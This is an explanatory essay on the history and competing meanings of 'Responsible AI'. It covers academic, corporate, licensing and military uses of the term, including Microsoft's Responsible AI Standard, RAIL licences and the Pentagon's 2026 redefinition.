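# "Responsible AI": the history of the term and its competing meanings

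## What "responsible" means, and where the phrase came from

"Responsible AI" is a label for the effort to build and use artificial intelligence in ways that a society can accept, and for the rules, teams and products that result. Researchers, companies, governments, armed forces and people who write software licences use it for different things. In Britain it names a field of publicly funded research, and the BRAID programme (Bridging Responsible AI Divides) has £15.9 million to spend on it between 2022 and 2028. Microsoft has an Office of Responsible AI. The US defence department has issued Responsible AI policy, and Responsible AI Licenses let people use a model or code on condition that they avoid certain uses.

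The main history of the label, Tollon and Vallor's *The Responsible AI Ecosystem* (2025), comes from BRAID itself. It identifies four current uses of the term: a research agenda, an ambition for governance, a desirable kind of product, and a community of stakeholders. It finds no agreed definition, even among people who use the term sincerely. Much of the difficulty comes from the word "responsible", which had several meanings long before anyone applied it to software.

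### Meanings and bearers

Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants. People who call the firm responsible may mean that it has good character and will probably keep behaving decently. They may also mean that it has to answer for what the software does, so that a rejected applicant can demand an explanation and get one. A lawyer usually means that the firm is liable and will have to pay if a court finds discrimination. "Responsible" can also mean taking care over effects that have not happened yet, including effects on people who will never be the firm's customers. The philosopher Hans Jonas gave this forward-looking meaning its modern importance by arguing that human duties grow with human power, until they extend to future generations and the natural world.

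A firm can easily be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. It can be conscientious and still lose a lawsuit over a fault it had no way of finding, or stay inside the law for years despite being careless. A firm that calls its AI responsible benefits from the good impression the first meaning creates without committing itself to the other three. This leads to worries about ethics washing, which means advertising ethical commitments that change little in practice.

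Someone also has to bear the responsibility. The adjective in "Responsible AI" describes the AI, but that doesn't give the software duties, just as "responsible gambling" places duties on people and not on the games. Answering for a decision takes someone who can understand a complaint and make amends, and software owns nothing from which to pay damages. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, distinguished in 1976 between deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, and choosing, which takes human judgement. Tollon and Vallor conclude that responsibility is for humans. But in the 2000s, researchers in "machine ethics" tried to design software that could make moral decisions itself, and their work influenced the first academic writing about Responsible AI.

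People who use the label differ on what "responsible" describes. Some apply it to the product, and call a system responsible when it is fair, explainable and secure. *A Mulching Proposal*, a satirical paper by Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019), exposes a weakness in that reading by describing a system for turning elderly people into food and improving it until it is fair, accountable and transparent. Others apply the word to the maker, to the user who puts a sound system to a bad purpose, or to the whole process through which a society decides what gets built. The choice matters most after an accident. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Dignum (2017) asks who is to blame when a self-driving car injures a pedestrian, and considers the builder of the sensors, the builder of the software that picks the path, the authorities who allowed the car on the road, the owner who adjusted its settings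 and, last, the car itself.

### Responsible research and innovation

European research policy already used "responsible" in the forward-looking sense. Responsible research and innovation (RRI) is the idea that innovators should steer new technology toward socially desirable ends while they are still developing it. Its best-known definition comes from René von Schomberg, an official in the European Commission's research directorate who was writing in his own name. *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation* (Von Schomberg, 2013) defines RRI as an open process in which "societal actors and innovators become mutually responsive to each other" and together consider whether an innovation and the resulting products are ethically acceptable, sustainable and desirable.

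In conference notes published by Fondazione Bassetti (2011), an earlier version has von Schomberg saying "mutually responsible" instead of "mutually responsive". If the note-taker heard correctly, the later wording dropped the idea that people can call each other to account and required them only to listen and adjust.

Von Schomberg introduces the definition with the story of a flying machine. Early in the eighteenth century, a Portuguese priest, Bartolomeu de Gusmão, told his king that he had found a way to travel through the air, and warned that criminals would use it to flee abroad. The king gave Gusmão the sole right to perfect the machine and threatened to execute anyone who copied it. Responsibility meant keeping an invention in the right hands. This changed with markets, where any firm can sell and improve a technology. The state checks that products work, are well made and are safe,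 but leaves buyers to decide whether they do any good. This makes someone responsible for the risks but no one in particular for the benefits.

RRI is meant to close that gap. Von Schomberg takes his standard for "good" from the Treaty on European Union, whose aims include social justice, environmental protection and a competitive economy. He argues that Europeans agreed on the treaty democratically, whereas they will never agree on one idea of the good life. The treaty does not rank its aims, however, so there is still much room for disagreement. He also makes responsibility collective, because a modern innovation seldom has a single author and often does harm that nobody intended. One of his cases is the Dutch electronic patient record. The government dropped it in 2011, after 15 years and €300 million, when the senate voted it down over privacy problems that the project had left until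 very late.

Tollon and Vallor misread him at one point, which affects how they describe RRI's legacy. They quote his remark that responsibility for modern innovations attaches mainly to the properties of products, and less to their owners and creators, as though it were RRI's position. In his chapter, he is describing the market arrangement, and a few lines later he writes that the call for RRI puts that arrangement in question. His scheme covers both the product and the process.

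The idea entered EU research funding through Horizon 2020, a programme that began in 2014. It treated RRI as a cross-cutting issue that applied to every field of research. By then Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten had given RRI a more practical form. Their 2013 paper defined responsible innovation as "taking care of the future" by acting together as stewards of today's science and technology, and gave it four dimensions: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness.

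To see what each meaning requires, suppose the hiring software firm plans to score applicants by how closely they resemble people its clients hired in the past.

Anticipation means working out the consequences of the software before building it, including what happens if it succeeds. If past hires were mostly men, the software may learn to favour men. If every large employer in a city buys it, an applicant with an unusual career history may get the same rejection from all of them. Reflexivity means that the team examines its own assumptions and interests. Its members have assumed that past hires were good hires and that a quick decision is a better one, and they earn more if they keep assuming it. Inclusion means bringing in job-seekers, recruiters, disabled applicants and perhaps a trade union, early enough for their objections to change the design. The other three affect the product only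 if the firm is also responsive, meaning that it can change the scoring method, delay the launch or give up the product because of what it has learned.

The procedure doesn't set a limit on the gap between men's and women's scores or identify whom a rejected applicant could sue. Collective responsibility suits a research funder who wants better projects, but it is much less useful to a person with a grievance, who needs someone in particular to answer for it.

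### The academic sense

Computer scientists took up the phrase to address a different problem, that of machines that act without a person directing each step. Virginia Dignum, then at Delft University of Technology, was one of the first to build a programme around it. *Responsible Autonomy* (Dignum, 2017), dated 9 June, has a section headed "Responsible Artificial Intelligence". Its premise is that designers should make AI systems take ethical considerations into account, and do so in accountable, responsible and transparent ways.

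The work begins with design. Every system reflects choices about what matters, and Dignum wants designers to state those choices openly instead of leaving them implicit in the code. Her method is value-sensitive design, an older approach that turns a value into a norm and the norm into a technical requirement. For the hiring software, the value might be fairness and the norm that equally qualified people get equal consideration. The requirement might then be a limit on the difference between groups' selection rates. Someone still has to choose the limit, but there is now a record of the choice and the reason for it.

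Dignum then asks who takes the decision when a system faces a moral dilemma, and sets out four arrangements:

- A person keeps control, and responsibility stays with that person.
- Rules built into the surroundings keep the dilemma from arising, as on a smart highway that controls the cars, and responsibility lies with institutions.
- The system reasons about right and wrong itself, as an "artificial moral agent".
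- The system picks at random, in which case nobody is responsible.

She writes that even if an artificial moral agent's algorithm cannot explain its decision, one can point to the machine as the cause and "claim it to be the directly responsible entity". This conflicts much less than it seems to with the rule that Responsible AI is about people, because she defines responsibility as being in charge of something or being the cause of its success or failure, and puts blame and liability under accountability. A machine is responsible in this sense roughly as an icy step is responsible for a fall. In the same paper, she insists on a clear "chain of responsibility" that links the machine's decision to its user, owner, manufacturer and developer.

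In her September article, Dignum defines responsibility as the role of people together with a system's capability to answer for its decisions and to identify errors, so the term now includes answerability as well. She rests Responsible AI on three pillars: a society that accepts responsibility for AI's effects, through training, codes of conduct and liability law; systems that can reason about human values; and participation by people from different cultures. She also writes that no system can be truly intelligent unless it understands responsibility, which is somewhat at odds with her statement about a page later that AI systems are tools under the full responsibility of their owners or users.

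Accountability, responsibility and transparency appear together again in Delft Design for Values' *The ART of AI Design* (2018) and in lecture slides by Dignum (2019), where responsibility includes a "chain of responsible actors". *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Dignum, 2022) later puts more emphasis on people, describing its subject as how and why people design systems, and who takes part.

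In the academic sense, responsibility lies with everyone from developer to user, and with the institutions that set their rules. This sense rules out a way of working in which designers hide their value choices and nobody can trace a decision back to a person, but it doesn't ban any particular use of AI.

The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, which the Université de Montréal released in December 2018 after public consultation, fits this sense and is stricter about machines. In its title, "responsible" describes the development, not the AI. Under its principle of responsibility, one of ten, only human beings can be responsible for decisions, including those that follow an AI system's recommendation. The declaration adds that it is unreasonable to blame the people who made or used a reliable AI system if it causes harm when used as intended.

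### How far the label descends from RRI

*Unravelling Responsible AI* (Reyes-Cruz, Perez Vallejos and colleagues, 2025), a review of academic definitions, treats Responsible AI as RRI applied to one technology. This is a reasonable description of how the ideas fit together, but it oversimplifies the history. Neither of Dignum's 2017 papers cites von Schomberg, Stilgoe or Owen. For their method, the papers cite Batya Friedman and Jeroen van den Hoven, who wrote on value-sensitive design.

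Van den Hoven is probably the link between the two traditions. *Responsible research and innovation*, a paper on how RRI emerged in EU policy, lists his work on value-sensitive design among the sources of "responsible innovation". He also taught at Delft, where Dignum worked. The two traditions seem more likely to share a source than to have come one from the other, although a missing citation is weak evidence that people at the same university didn't know of each other's work.

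Some work on responsible AI does draw directly on RRI. Marina Jirotka and colleagues applied RRI to computing in *Responsible Research and Innovation in the Digital Age* (2017), with a framework for information technology research called AREA Plus. British work in this tradition, including BRAID, cites the RRI literature and uses its ideas. For much of the other work on responsible AI, the strongest demonstrable link to RRI is the shared word "responsible".

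It is also uncertain when the term originated. Tollon and Vallor write that it emerged in 2017 as a reassuring banner for research at AI companies and large consulting firms. The evidence supports that year, but it is less clear that companies used the term first. Dignum was treating Responsible AI as an existing research topic by June 2017, while the statements of principles that Tollon and Vallor cite from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft date from 2018 and 2019. Companies may well have used the phrase less formally before then. Tollon and Vallor's chronology also needs some care, because their text dates Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to late 2021, while their timeline correctly gives 2020.

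In 2019, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared more than 80 sets of AI ethics guidelines from around the world and found that they converged on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. According to Reyes-Cruz and colleagues, the three also found that the guidelines rarely defined responsibility. Where they could identify a meaning, it was usually acting with integrity or settling who was legally and morally liable. Fewer documents used the word to mean addressing the underlying causes of possible harm, which is closer to the forward-looking care that RRI calls for.

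## Company principles and licences for users

Outside universities, "Responsible AI" gained two more meanings at about the same time. In the corporate sense, a company makes promises about its own conduct. It publishes AI principles, which list values such as fairness and transparency, and appoints staff to apply them. In the licensing sense, a developer lets other people use a model or code but forbids certain uses.

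### How companies took up the label

The date 2017 fits companies' use of the phrase "Responsible AI" better than it fits the principles, staff and procedures they attached to it over the next two years. Tollon and Vallor list Meta, Google, Microsoft, IBM, PwC and Accenture as having produced internal Responsible AI documents since 2017, but the documents with definite dates, such as Google's 2018 principles, come later. Microsoft wrote the first version of its Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook, in 2019, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Meta set up a Responsible AI team in the same year. The companies' own accounts are too vague to settle the date. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), for example, describes a programme that the company has been building for "nearly a decade".

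Companies could have called this work "ethics", which already had a large academic literature. Tollon and Vallor suggest that companies liked the vague approval that "responsible" conveys, whereas "ethics" raises open questions, such as what justice requires, that a company may not want to ask. "Responsible" can also imply that following the right process is enough, and that engineers with checklists and fairness benchmarks can therefore do the job without experts on values or rights.

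They offer this interpretation as one possible reason, but some of the history fits it poorly. Timnit Gebru co-led an ethical AI team at Google, and Microsoft commissioned a human rights assessment of AI in 2018, before it had a Standard.

### From principle to product at Microsoft

Microsoft has six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. They are very general. On accountability, Microsoft writes that "People should be accountable for AI systems". This agrees with the academic sense but does not specify which people.

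Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard turns the company's principles into requirements. Microsoft revised it in 2022, added rules for generative AI in 2023 and rebuilt it in the year to mid-2026. One chapter now covers AI that Microsoft develops, and another covers other firms' AI applications that it deploys. Some requirements always apply, while others apply only to certain systems, such as agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps, using other software) or chatbots that hold emotional conversations.

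Suppose a Microsoft team built software that ranks job applicants, using a language model to read their CVs. The team would answer a few factual questions about the product, and an automated system would use the answers to select the requirements that apply. The team would then follow three steps from a risk framework by NIST, the US standards institute. It would map the risks, such as women ranking lower than equally qualified men. It would measure how often that happens. Then it would manage the problem, perhaps by changing the scoring or having a recruiter check every rejection, and tell customers about the remaining limits.

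This product would almost certainly need a further review because it affects people's careers. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI runs a Sensitive Uses programme for systems that could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Its reviewers advise the team on how to build and release the system. A council of senior executives, led by president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott, meets quarterly to oversee the whole programme.

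The workload of Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team has grown. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the team took on more than 450 cases, nearly a quarter of all those it has handled since 2019. More than 30% involved agents or other AI that acts with some autonomy, and nearly 30% involved systems built for a particular customer. Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release.

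Besides reviewing launches, responsible AI staff now train engineers, test products by attacking them, prepare for incidents, write documentation for customers and do a good deal of legal compliance. Microsoft analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws while rebuilding the Standard, and it uses the Sensitive Uses criteria as an early sign that regulators may class a product as high-risk. Some of what the company first promised voluntarily now helps it meet obligations it would have anyway.

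*Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, by two Google vice presidents (Richardson and King, 2026), describes a similar arrangement, with governance that runs from early research to monitoring after launch.

In the corporate sense, then, the company is responsible, and the label forbids whatever the company's current rules forbid.

### The charge of ethics washing

Critics suspect that these promises change little in practice, and one early count gives them some support. As Tollon and Vallor report, Paul de Laat found in 2021 that only half of 24 large technology firms with AI guidelines had taken any concrete steps to apply them. The count predates the boom in generative AI, so it is weak evidence about what the same firms do now.

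In 2023, as companies raced to sell generative AI, Microsoft and Meta broke up teams that worked on responsible AI. Microsoft still has its Office of Responsible AI, with a larger caseload than ever, but the breakups showed that a company can dissolve such a team whenever it likes, without asking anyone outside.

In February 2025, Google dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons or for applications "likely to cause harm". The weapons pledge had been unusually useful to outsiders because they could tell whether Google had broken it, which is much harder with a principle such as fairness. Both Google and Microsoft now describe their principles as a "north star", which suggests a direction more than a limit.

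Google has also widened what it means by responsibility. On its policy pages, the company includes both reducing risks and helping to improve people's lives and solve social and scientific problems. There is a good case for counting benefits, and responsible research and innovation (RRI) counts them too, but RRI gives people outside the company a part in deciding what counts as a benefit. Google's definition allows the company to treat a product launch as responsible based on its own estimate of the product's benefits.

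In the companies' defence, there is real work behind Microsoft's principles as of 2026. Microsoft has certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, for products that include Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot. This is an outside check, although it concerns the company's management more than the effects of its products. In the past year, Microsoft also worked with ten outside firms on general risk testing, and with eight firms and government institutes on severe dangers such as biological and cyber weapons.

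It is less clear how often the procedures stop a company from doing something it wants to do. Measuring that would require counting the products refused, delayed or withdrawn, since the number of reviews shows only how much effort a company makes. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) says that building trustworthy AI is "good for business". Where that is true, a company has reason to do the work whatever it calls it. The promises matter most when they conflict with business, and the team closures and the end of Google's weapons pledge suggest that companies can abandon them in such cases.

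Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, finds that more organisations are adopting responsible AI policies, but that this work is not keeping pace with their deployment of AI.

### What makes a licence a RAIL

Companies sometimes cite restrictions on their users as evidence of their own responsibility. In 2024 a US government agency asked whether freely downloadable models might reduce equity in fields such as healthcare and education. Meta answered partly by citing its Llama 2 language model's policy, which prohibits certain high-risk uses (Henderson and Lemley, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, 2024).

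In the licensing sense, such restrictions make a release responsible. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, date the first proposal for these licences to 2018, and the RAIL initiative, which promotes them, says it began in 2019. The licences were meant for researchers who could not afford to have their own legal agreements drafted and so had to choose between releasing a model without restrictions and not releasing it. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers who had used one of the licences, and a common theme was that they wanted to share their work but worried about what others would do with it.

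The RAIL initiative defines a RAIL licence as one with behavioural-use clauses, which forbid particular uses. The licence must also require anyone who passes on the licensed material, or something derived from it, to impose at least the same restrictions on the next user. The prefix "Open" means the material is free of charge and recipients may license it, and anything they make from it, on terms they choose, as long as the restrictions stay in place. A final letter shows what the restrictions cover, so an OpenRAIL-M applies to a model and an OpenRAIL-D to a dataset.

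An early example is the licence for BLOOM, a multilingual language model from a research collaboration called BigScience. Among other things, it forbids using the model to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The restrictions also cover models made by training BLOOM further, but not the underlying source code, which was already under ordinary open-source terms.

*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes an online generator that lets developers put together their own licence from ten compulsory clauses and 15 optional ones. The compulsory clauses forbid discrimination on legally protected grounds, faking a person's voice or appearance without consent, and use in weaponry or warfare. Because of the ban on weaponry and warfare, this sense of "responsible AI" conflicts directly with the military one.

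If the hiring software firm built its product on a model with such a licence, it could not use the model to discriminate against women, and it would have to hold later users to the same rule. The licence places these duties on users and does not commit the model's developer to anything about its own conduct. A developer could train a model carelessly, on data it had no right to use, and still release it under a Responsible AI License.

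Even an OpenRAIL does not meet the best-known definition of open source, which the Open Source Initiative maintains. McDuff and colleagues list four freedoms that the open-source community expects: to run software for any purpose, to study it, to pass it on, and to distribute modified versions. An OpenRAIL can allow users to modify and share a model, but forbidding even one use breaks the first freedom. Better drafting cannot fix this, because the licence is meant to forbid certain uses.

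### How many models carry one

Most of the figures come from Hugging Face, the main website where developers share models. The studies count only models that state a licence. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a category called "ML" licences, which seems to be wider than RAIL.

| Date | Share of licensed models | Number of models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 1% | 209 | McDuff and colleagues, 2024 |
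| January 2023 | 10% | 4,035 | McDuff and colleagues, 2024 |
| January 2024 | 24.0% | 41,700 | McDuff and colleagues, 2024 |
| April 2025 | 19.0% ("ML" licences) | 114,797 | Jewitt and colleagues, 2025 |
| May 2025 | 12.1% | about 78,000 | McDuff and colleagues, 2025 |

Between January 2024 and May 2025, the number of models with these licences nearly doubled, but their share of licensed models halved because the total rose from about 174,000 to almost 650,000. The two counts by McDuff and colleagues may not be exactly comparable, because they put 3,566 models under the Llama 2 licence in a separate category in the earlier count but treated all licences with behavioural-use clauses as RAILs in the later one. Including the Llama 2 models would raise the January 2024 share to about 26% and make the fall slightly larger. Using the figure from Jewitt and colleagues would make it much smaller.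 The share probably fell, but it is hard to say by how much.

The image generator Stable Diffusion, which came with a licence of this kind, contributed a lot to the early growth. Some developers have since dropped such restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek included behavioural-use clauses in the licence for its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that does not restrict uses.

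Downloads show a different trend. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models with unrestricted licences account for a falling share of downloads, and that models with acceptable-use policies have mostly taken their place. Both trends can be true if a few very popular models carry restrictions and many little-used ones do not.

### Whether the restrictions reach later users

A RAIL works as intended only if its terms still apply when others reuse the model. Jewitt and colleagues traced models from Hugging Face into about 136,000 software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In 35.5% of the steps from model to application, developers replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. A newer study, *Don't Trust the Label* by Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), found that machine-learning licences, a category that includes OpenRAIL and Llama licences, were kept in only 4.2%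 of such steps. StarCoder, a model that writes program code, has such a licence, but 314 of the 321 applications that used it and stated a licence had a different type.

Licences also tend to become less restrictive within Hugging Face as people adapt one model into another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found this pattern in a study of 1.86 million models on the platform.

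These studies compare licence labels, so they probably overstate the number of breaches. A developer can put an application's own code under the MIT licence and still respect separate terms for the model inside it. An application that fetches its model from Hugging Face each time it runs may not be redistributing the model. But a programmer who reads only the application's licence will not learn that some uses are forbidden.

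Confusion seems to explain part of the loss. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined developers' discussions of licensing problems. Questions about licences made up 21.1% of the discussions about language models, against 3.6% of those about ordinary open-source code. The researchers also found at least one licence conflict in 52% of the supply chains they examined, but that figure includes conflicts between conventional licences, so it is not a failure rate for RAILs. They reported 60 conflicts to developers, who had confirmed 11 and fixed eight by the time of writing.

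### Whether a court would enforce them

Even a restriction that reaches the user may have no legal force. Henderson and Lemley, who write about US law, argue that copyright largely does not cover a model's outputs or its weights (the numbers it learns in training). A copyright licence gives permission to do something that only the copyright owner could otherwise do. If copyright doesn't cover the weights, the user doesn't need that permission, and the developer can't enforce the licence's conditions by withdrawing it.

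The developer could instead try to enforce the terms as a contract, but federal copyright law may override a contract claim under state law. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, which is especially damaging for a RAIL because its second condition is meant to bind people who have never dealt with the original developer.

At the end of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had sought damages or a court order to enforce such terms, although some had suspended users' accounts. Developers had had obvious opportunities, such as when people used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without their consent, which licence terms would prohibit. The San Francisco city attorney relied on California's business law when suing website owners over images of this kind. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are harmful, partly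 because private restrictions can discourage honest research and limit competition.

The licences' supporters had already argued against waiting for legislation. McDuff and colleagues argue that AI changes faster than the law and that general rules cannot allow for the faults of a particular model. A translation model that often makes mistakes may be fine for holiday reading but dangerous for medical documents, and its developer is well placed to rule out the dangerous use. In their 2025 paper, McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that courts have not tested the clauses, and they call for better ways to detect violations, such as a public channel for complaints and hidden marks that identify a model or its output.

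This explains why a developer might want a RAIL, but it does not answer the copyright objection. Even if better tools could prove that someone had used a model for a forbidden purpose, a court would still have to decide whether the licence bound that person. Unless courts rule that these licences are binding, the restrictions will mainly affect people who read them and are willing to comply, and companies whose lawyers don't want to risk a court case.

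## Government and military use

In civilian policy, governments apply "Responsible AI" to other people's conduct as well as their own. In June 2019, an expert committee under China's science ministry published *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*, subtitled "Develop Responsible Artificial Intelligence". Its eight principles include harmony, fairness, privacy, and secure and controllable AI. The committee wanted a system of accountability covering developers, users and people affected by AI, but left the details to others. Australia's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, in force since September 2024, is much narrower. Federal agencies must name an official to implement it and publish a statement on how they use AI. The policy exempts defence and the intelligence agencies.

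### Five principles and 64 lines of effort

The US Department of Defense has had its own rules since February 2020, when it adopted five AI Ethical Principles. Suppose the army wants software that picks out enemy vehicles in drone video. The principles would require the following:

- Responsible: the department's personnel use appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for how they develop and use the software.
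- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias, such as a tendency to mistake buses for troop carriers in regions missing from the training data.
- Traceable: the people involved understand the software well enough, and can audit its data, design and documentation.
- Reliable: the software has a well-defined use, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness for that use throughout its life.
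- Governable: people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the software off.

"Responsible" names both the first of the department's five principles and the policy as a whole. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, describes Responsible AI as the department's approach to putting all five principles into effect. An officer who took full responsibility for untested software would therefore satisfy the first principle but still break the policy.

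None of the five principles prohibits a type of weapon. In theory, a missile that selects its own targets could meet all five if the department had tested it, understood it and could deactivate it.

In May 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the principles in a memorandum and added six tenets for carrying them out. The tenets cover governance, the trust of soldiers who use AI, an AI product's life from design onward, requirements for new systems, cooperation with allies and industry, and the workforce. The department's 2022 *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* divided this work into 64 lines of effort and assigned them to particular offices.

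The Pathway presents Responsible AI as a way to adopt AI faster. Soldiers hesitate to rely on a system they don't trust, and testing and monitoring give them grounds to trust it, so the system should come into use sooner. Like Microsoft's business case for trustworthy AI, this argument gives no reason to keep a safeguard if soldiers would use the system without it.

### What changed in January 2026

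Pete Hegseth, as Secretary of War, redefined the term in a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026. The memorandum deals with the subject in one paragraph, under a heading that begins "Clarifying 'Responsible AI' at the DoW". "DoW" stands for Department of War, a second name for the Department of Defense that an executive order introduced in September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

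In its memorandum, the Department of War (2026) rejects models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with objectively truthful answers, and requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth gave the department's AI office 90 days to produce benchmarks for objectivity, which would become a main criterion for buying models. He gave procurement officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, and ordered the AI office to align all existing AI guidance with the memorandum.

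The paragraph describes which models to avoid but does not define Responsible AI. Hegseth defined it in a speech at SpaceX the same month. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that he said the term now means "objectively truthful AI capabilities", used securely and within the laws that govern the department.

Hegseth's new definition keeps security, obedience to the law, and the old aim of faster adoption. GAO describes that aim as speeding up adoption while following "lawful and ethical principles", but the new definition keeps only the lawful part.

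He dropped one of the five principles by name, saying "Gone are the days of equitable AI". He was attacking diversity policies, but the 2020 principle was about unintended bias, which for vehicle-spotting software is largely a matter of accuracy. Software that mistakes buses for troop carriers in one region is not objectively truthful. If staff stop looking for such errors because the word "equitable" has become suspect, the department will lose a test that it seems to need under its new definition.

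What happens to the other principles is much less clear. The memorandum does not mention them, and in Lopez's account, the speech did not mention auditing a system or switching it off. The memorandum's standard of truthful "responses to user prompts" suits a chatbot better than a swarm of drones.

The 2020 principles still seem to be formally in effect. The memorandum does not repeal them, and nine months later GAO was still using them to define Responsible AI. But Hegseth also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. Because the principles were set by memorandum rather than statute, the board could probably waive them for a project they were delaying.

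The redefinition also shifts obligations from the department to its suppliers. In the 2020 principles, the department mainly made commitments about its own people and systems. Hegseth's paragraph mainly requires suppliers to provide a model without ideological tuning or usage limits, while the department commits to staying within the law.

### The arguments over speed

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race, in which the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. He wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also wants to find faults by giving new tools to operators, collecting their feedback within days and sending out updates. On this view, long reviews also harm soldiers, who have to fight with worse equipment in the meantime.

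The department also argues that elected leaders and the law, not a software company, should decide how the country fights. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

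Critics worry most about weapons. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that researchers and international organisations have long wanted strict regulation because AI weapons could behave unpredictably, endanger soldiers and civilians, and escalate a war quickly. Another objection is that the definition's standard of lawfulness adds nothing to the department's existing duties, since it has to obey the law whatever it calls its AI.

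The two policies rest on opposite views of testing. In 2022 the department treated testing as a way to win soldiers' trust and so speed up adoption. The 2026 memorandum lists "test and evaluation" among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers". Either view could be right for some systems. A weak chatbot for office work may do little harm while its users find the faults, but a faulty system for finding targets could kill someone before anyone reports the fault.

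### What the auditors found

GAO's report of 14 October 2026 suggests that the older policy was faltering well before Hegseth redefined it. The department's Responsible AI Working Council, its main forum for coordinating this work, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an online news summary of the report. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, four parts of the department had problems that they thought collaboration would have eased. The council has resumed meeting but still has no charter, and GAO warns that it could lapse again.

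The division that runs the programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, a finding that *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also highlights. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. In April 2026, 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort were still incomplete.

GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, including all the main armed services, about one AI project each. All ten had taken at least one step on governance, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Seven said they would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether they would. NPR reports that four officials said their project's requirements were not "aligned with Responsible AI tenets", while EconoTimes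 reports that no requirements matched the tenets. NPR's wording could mean that the projects conflicted with the policy, but EconoTimes' wording suggests only that nobody had written the policy into their requirements.

NPR also reports that six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Because looking for risks is part of the policy, the four who had identified none may be a greater concern, although some of the projects were at an early stage.

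GAO cautions that the ten projects cannot represent the department's total of at least 378. The survey ran from June to August 2025, so its results cannot show the effects of the January 2026 memorandum. They do show that the earlier policy had little force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets came in a memo rather than a department instruction, although the department had signalled that staff should implement them.

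The department agreed to GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after the report came out.

### International versions

Other governments have tried to agree on what responsible military AI means. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a *Blueprint for Action*. The blueprint states that people remain responsible and accountable for military AI and must not transfer that responsibility to machines. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, which again affirmed human responsibility. Neither the United States nor China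 endorsed it. Hegseth's memorandum, issued less than a month before the summit, may help explain the American decision.

The United States launched its own *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at the Hague summit. More than 50 countries have endorsed the declaration, which is not legally binding. Its measures include legal reviews, testing, oversight by senior officials, steps to minimise unintended bias, and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. These are largely the 2020 principles in a form that other governments can adopt. The declaration still includes the commitment on bias, although Hegseth has rejected the word "equitable" at home.

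Like the 2020 US policy, the declaration and the REAIM texts regulate how armed forces use AI but leave the choice of weapons open. Neither the declaration nor the REAIM texts ban autonomous weapons.

### When a licence forbids war

Licences made with the RAIL generator must include a ban on "weaponry or warfare", which can rule out uses an army wants. Suppose a university releases an image-recognition model under such a licence, and the army wants to use it in its vehicle-spotting software. The model would be responsible in the licensing sense but unacceptable in the sense the Pentagon has used since January 2026, because the licence restricts a lawful military use. Even thorough testing and operator training would not resolve the conflict.

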